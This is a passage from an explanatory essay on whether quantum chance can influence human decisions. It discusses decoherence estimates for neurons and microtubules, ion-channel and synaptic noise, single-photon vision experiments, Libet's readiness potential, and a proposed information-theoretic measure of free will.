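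Supporting Copenhagen doesn't require believing in a physical collapse. Of those who chose it, 63% thought the quantum state was only information about the odds of results, and 29% thought it was something real. If we add that 29% to the supporters of spontaneous collapse, about one respondent in seven seems committed to a real state that physically collapses. Theories in which the mind triggers or steers collapse need something like this minority view. A libertarian who needs only undetermined results has more support, because many who regard the quantum state as information also hold that nothing fixes the result of a measurement in advance.

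A survey can't show who is right, and most respondents thought the question was still open. About 58% expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations, and three-quarters thought a more complete theory would eventually replace quantum mechanics.

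## Whether quantum chance reaches decisions in the brain

Even if some quantum events are undetermined, they matter to human choice only if they change what brains do. People sometimes claim that the brain, like a quantum computer, keeps superpositions intact long enough to use them. A more modest claim is that a single chance event in the brain can be amplified until it changes what a person does. This could happen even if every superposition in the brain lasted only an instant. A Geiger counter, for example, turns the decay of one atom into an audible click without anything in the counter having to stay in a superposition.

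### How surroundings destroy a superposition

Interference survives only while nothing outside the system carries away information about its state. Suppose a system in the state 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ meets a passing molecule, which bounces off differently depending on whether the system is in |0⟩ or |1⟩. The two become entangled:

0.6 |0⟩|E₀⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩|E₁⟩

Here E₀ and E₁ are the molecule's possible states afterwards. Let c measure how much they overlap, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. The chance that a plus-or-minus measurement of the system gives plus is then

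P(plus) = ½ (0.36 + 0.64 + 2 × 0.48 × c) = 0.5 + 0.48c

With c = 1, this probability is 0.98, the same as for the undisturbed superposition. With c = 0, it is 0.5, the same as for a shuffled box of |0⟩s and |1⟩s, because the interference has gone. This loss of interference is called decoherence, and it happens even if nobody ever looks at the molecule. Decoherence does not make the individual result of a 0-or-1 measurement any less random, because the chance of getting 0 is 0.36 whatever the value of c.

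Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water. If the grain were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to hit it would destroy the superposition for all practical purposes. The molecule would barely move the grain but would carry away nearly all the information about its position.

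### Nerve cells and microtubules

When a nerve cell fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) rush in through its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. A cell in a superposition of firing and resting would therefore have a million ions in a superposition of inside and outside. A collision with a water molecule can distinguish positions more than about 0.03 nanometres apart, so one collision is enough to destroy the superposition. Tegmark calculated that it would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds even if only one ion crossed the membrane. With a million ions, any of which can give the cell's state away, it lasts about

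10⁻¹⁴ s ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ s

A nerve cell takes between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ seconds to fire, which is at least 10¹⁶ times as long.

Tegmark was mainly criticising a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They propose that superpositions occur in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin, which can take either of two shapes. In the theory, many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes, which eventually collapses by itself because of an effect of gravity. This would take about half a second for a billion tubulins spread over about a thousand nerve cells. Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

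Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and resting, but their theory does not need this. They object that Tegmark analysed the wrong superposition in the microtubule, a travelling wave in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. In their theory, atomic nuclei shift by only about their own width, roughly ten million times less. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition's lifetime is inversely proportional to this distance, so this change alone raises his estimate from 10⁻¹³ seconds to about 10⁻⁶. Further corrections for the electrical properties of tubulin and the fluid around it bring the figure to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They calculate 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if a protein gel and a layer of ordered water shield the microtubules. They also point out that in Tegmark's formula cooling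 shortens the lifetime of superpositions, whereas physicists cool quantum devices to preserve them.

The objection that Tegmark tested a different model seems fair. But the shielding is a conjecture, and without it even the corrected figure is thousands of times too short for a collapse that takes half a second. A later recalculation in *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on how the microtubule interacts with its surroundings. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review from a sceptical physicist's point of view, calls large-scale coherence in the brain very implausible. Mark Balaguer thinks most people qualified to judge the calculations would side with Tegmark, though he doesn't consider himself qualified (*Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, 2009). Tegmark adds that a long-lived superposition would have to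 act on nerve cells to affect what anyone experiences, and would decohere as soon as it acted on them.

Supporters of the theory also cite anaesthesia as evidence. Hagan and colleagues argue that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by disturbing weak quantum forces inside brain proteins. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College reported that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they were first given a drug that stabilises microtubules. This suggests that microtubules contribute to the anaesthetic's effect, but the drug might act through ordinary chemistry. Quantum forces hold every molecule together, so their presence in a protein isn't evidence of a long-lived superposition.

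Such experiments also provide very little evidence about choice. Even if consciousness depended on collapses in microtubules, a conscious rat might have no influence over their outcomes. Penrose holds that human understanding involves something no computer program could reproduce, but an event can be impossible to compute without being under anyone's control.

### From a channel to a nerve impulse

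Balaguer points out that Tegmark's argument, even if it succeeds, excludes only superpositions of large-scale brain states. A small undetermined event might still settle whether a nerve cell fires, and so which decision a person makes. Tegmark accepts something similar. He imagines a person who counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. A superposition of smiling and frowning would decohere as it formed, but the result could still seem random to her. A computer model of her brain might therefore need a random-number generator, though not a quantum computer.

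The smallest relevant events take place in ion channels, proteins that open and close like gates in a cell's membrane. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, describes recordings of single channels that switch between open and closed at irregular moments. The voltage across the membrane affects how often they switch, but researchers have found no rule for the individual switches. If a closed channel opens at an average rate α and an open one closes at a rate β, it is open for a fraction

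p = α / (α + β)

of the time. With 100 independent channels and p = 0.5, the number open at any moment is typically between 45 and 55. With 1,000 channels it is typically within about 16 of 500, so the variation falls from about 10% to about 3% of the average. Adding channels reduces the noise but never quite removes it.

This variation matters most when the cell is close to the voltage at which it fires. Above that threshold, sodium channels open in a chain reaction, and a fluctuation too small to matter at other voltages can start it. Braun's best example is the organs that sharks use to sense electric fields. The voltage in these cells rises and falls rhythmically, and its peaks come close to the threshold. Noise determines which peaks trigger an impulse, so the gaps between impulses cluster around whole multiples of the rhythm's period. A very weak outside signal can then noticeably change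 the odds of an impulse, which helps the shark find its prey.

More chance enters where one cell passes its signal to another. Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, reports that an impulse releases a packet of transmitter only about 35% of the time at a typical synapse in the cerebral cortex, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between synapses. At the synapses that carry signals from the senses or to the muscles, the release probability is close to 100%. So if chance affects what a person does, it is more likely to do so while she is deciding than while the command travels to her hand.

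### One photon and one answer

The best evidence that a single quantum event can change what a person reports comes from the eye. Recordings from toads confirmed decades ago that a rod cell can respond to one photon (*Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*). It is less clear whether the signal from one rod can get through the noise in the rest of the visual system.

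In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) tested whether three men could detect a single photon. Each man sat in the dark for more than half an hour before each session. The apparatus produced photons in pairs, sending one to a camera and the other towards the eye, so the camera showed when exactly one photon was on its way. Two sounds marked two brief intervals, and the participant said which interval had contained the photon and how confident he was.

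In 2,420 trials with a single photon, the participants were right 51.6% of the time. Chance alone would give a result at least this good about one time in eighteen. But only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so even someone who noticed every signal and guessed otherwise would be right only

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53

of the time. When the participants were most confident, they were right 60% of the time, which chance would produce only about once in a thousand such experiments. No participant's results were significant on their own, however, and the 60% comes from roughly 250 trials.

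*Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (Holmes, Victora and colleagues, 2018) calls experiments with single-photon sources the best evidence yet that people can see one photon. But *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) compared people's answers with the output of primate retinas and concluded that retinal processing prevents anyone from perceiving a single photon. *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (van der Reep and Löffler, 2025) also cites evidence that people need at least two photons to see light.

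A single photon can change whether someone reports a flash, even if nobody can see a photon on its own. In the 1940s, Selig Hecht and colleagues found that people could report flashes from which their rods absorbed only about five to seven photons. Suppose someone reports a flash whenever her rods absorb at least six photons, and a lamp gives identical flashes from which they absorb six on average. The number absorbed varies at random, so she reports only about 55% of the flashes. In about 16% of all flashes, her rods absorb exactly six photons, and one fewer would have changed her answer.

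Untrained people need much more light, about 70 photons at the front of the eye, to notice a flash half the time (*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*). Still, quantum events in the eye can evidently affect what people report. This doesn't show that the same happens in ordinary decisions, because rods are specialised for amplifying faint light, and the person is trying to report the event, not influence it.

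### Does averaging remove the noise?

Eddington thought the variations of single atoms average out in large groups. By the same reasoning, noise in single cells should disappear when thousands act together.

Whether this removes chance from a decision depends on how closely balanced the options are. Suppose Ralph's brain has one group of synapses that favours chocolate pie and an equally large group that favours apple, and he orders whichever pie gets more releases. If the chance of release is 0.36 in the chocolate group and 0.35 in the apple group, or 0.35 in both, his probability of ordering chocolate (ignoring exact ties) is as follows:

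| Synapses in each group | 0.36 against 0.35 | 0.35 against 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | more than 0.99999 | 0.5 |

Averaging over enough synapses therefore makes even a slight preference reliable. This leaves fewer choices to chance, but never removes chance from a perfectly balanced one. With 100,000 synapses in each group, a difference of half a percentage point makes the favoured pie about 99% likely to be chosen.

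The table assumes that the synapses act independently. Braun argues that real brains contain feedback loops that can amplify noise instead of smoothing it. Brembs (2010), in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, mentions a study that observed such amplification directly in the cortex of rodents. A disturbance that doubles at each step is about a million times larger after twenty steps.

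### Useful unpredictability

If noise never reached behaviour, animals might act much more uniformly than they do. Brembs argues that evolution has favoured some unpredictability because predictable animals get eaten. A fish usually escapes a sudden change in water pressure by bending away from it. The tentacled snake exploits this by startling the fish with a rear part of its body, which sends the fish into the snake's mouth. A cockroach runs away from a puff of air at varying angles, which makes it harder to catch.

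Animals can also control how much their behaviour varies. In one experiment, researchers heated a tethered fruit fly whenever it tried to turn left, and it learned to turn left less often. Sea snails can learn to make their irregular feeding movements more regular. Brembs concludes that brains have mechanisms for increasing or reducing variability, and compares this with evolution, which combines chance with lawful processes.

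These examples support the idea that organisms use unpredictability, much as Ann does when she plays matching pennies with a coin, but they don't show that the unpredictability is fundamental. For instance, the structured turns of flies in featureless surroundings suggest a system that greatly magnifies small differences, but a deterministic system can do that too. Brembs says that quantum chance must contribute something, since quantum fluctuations occur, but that there are too few data to estimate how much. He also says that no one uses "freedom" to mean chance alone.

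### Quantum noise and thermal noise

Most of the randomness that neuroscientists measure may come from heat. Ion channels switch much faster at higher temperatures. Braun infers from this that the source is probably Brownian motion, the constant jostling of surrounding molecules, and that there is no need to invoke quantum uncertainty. This matters to libertarians because thermal noise in classical physics does not violate determinism, as Yurchenko (2022) points out in *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*. If molecules were like tiny billiard balls, their earlier positions and speeds would fix when each channel opened, although nobody could predict it.

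Balaguer asked several neuroscientists about this. Christof Koch replied that nobody yet knows how much of the noise comes from amplified quantum fluctuations and how much from classical statistics. Sebastian Seung called it more of a question for physics than for neuroscience. Georgiev, in a proposal similar to Beck and Eccles's, treats transmitter release as a quantum measurement in which a vibration tunnels through a barrier in the release proteins. But the measured release probability of 0.35 doesn't by itself favour this explanation, because thermal noise could produce the same figure.

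However, thermal noise might itself be partly quantum. The 0.03 nanometres in Tegmark's calculation is the typical quantum wavelength of a water molecule at body temperature, and the molecule is only about ten times as wide. An uncertainty of that size in its position is enough to change the angle at which it bounces off another molecule, and later collisions would magnify the change. So if quantum outcomes are undetermined, the jostling that opens an ion channel may be undetermined too. In Bohmian mechanics, hidden particle positions would determine all of this jostling.

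### Has neuroscience shown that decisions are determined?

The philosopher Ted Honderich argued that neuroscientists everywhere understand causes as making their effects necessary. Balaguer replies that this is false, since standard textbooks describe transmitter release and the firing of nerve cells in terms of probabilities. These descriptions commit neuroscientists to neither determinism nor indeterminism, because the probabilities might reflect either hidden causes or real chance.

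Honderich also appealed to everyday experience, in which events have explanations and no spoon has ever "mysteriously levitated at breakfast". Balaguer answers that we have no idea whether many ordinary events, such as coin tosses or catching chickenpox, are determined. A determinist can suggest hidden causes, but needs evidence that they exist. Balaguer gives the same reply to the weaker claim that chance among particles cancels out and leaves every large-scale event almost certain.

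The best-known laboratory evidence comes from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, begins about 550 milliseconds before a voluntary movement. Libet found that people become aware of intending to move only 350 to 400 milliseconds after it begins. Some writers concluded that the brain makes the decision before the person is aware of it. Balaguer suggests that the readiness potential might instead indicate that a decision is coming, without affecting which option the person will choose. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of one side of the brain influenced whether people raised their left or right finger when they heard a click. Balaguer replies that influencing a choice from outside doesn't show that something determines it when nobody interferes.

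These replies show that neuroscience has not established determinism, but they are less helpful to someone who wants evidence of freedom. Balaguer accepts that unconscious factors influence torn decisions at least sometimes, and perhaps very often, which makes those decisions less free on his theory. He claims only that there is no good evidence either way on whether they always do.

### Measuring free will in bits

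Georgiev goes further and tries to calculate how much free will a brain has. If an agent's options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the amount is

F = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

This is Shannon's formula for the average information gained by learning a result. Someone equally likely to choose vanilla or chocolate ice cream has 1 bit of free will. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 she has about 0.81 bits, and if she is certain to choose vanilla she has none. A synapse with a release probability of 0.35 has 0.934 bits per impulse, and a typical cell in the cortex with 7,500 synapses has about 7,000 bits. Georgiev multiplies this by the number of such cells and how often they fire to get more than 96 terabytes of free will per second.

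The calculation assumes that release is fundamentally random, because Georgiev does not count probabilities that only reflect ignorance. It also adds up differences that may never affect what a person does. Under Georgiev's formula, someone choosing between two flavours has at most 1 bit of free will, however many synapses take part.

The more serious problem is that the formula measures unpredictability. A doctor who always prescribes the drug she has most reason to prescribe gets 0 bits. If noise makes her act against her reasons 5% of the time, she gets 0.29 bits, and if her choice is as random as a coin toss, she gets the maximum of 1. So her score rises as her reasons matter less. Georgiev mentions a gazelle that escapes from lions by jumping unpredictably to the left or right, but the randomness that saves it doesn't let it control which way it jumps.

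In *Evolution of Consciousness* (2023), Georgiev describes measurement results as choices that quantum systems make. In that sense, a radium atom chooses when to decay, so calling a person's decision a choice no longer distinguishes it from any other quantum event.

### What a traced decision would establish

Suppose neuroscientists found that a woman's snap decision to smile depended on a single ion channel opening, and that a quantum event had given the channel an even chance of staying closed. Had it stayed closed, she would have frowned. If nothing in the past fixed that event, her action was open. Kane's account of the businesswoman requires quantum events to be amplified in this way, so the discovery would remove an important scientific doubt about it.

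It would not show that she controlled whether she smiled. Imagine that surgeons now replace the channel with a tiny device containing a radioactive atom, which opens at the same moments with the same odds:

P(smile | channel) = P(smile | device) = 0.5

Her action is as open as before, and her reasons influence it just as much. Balaguer might say the channel was part of her deciding, but the device now occupies the same place in the same process. If she doesn't control when the atom decays, we need a further reason to think she controlled the channel.
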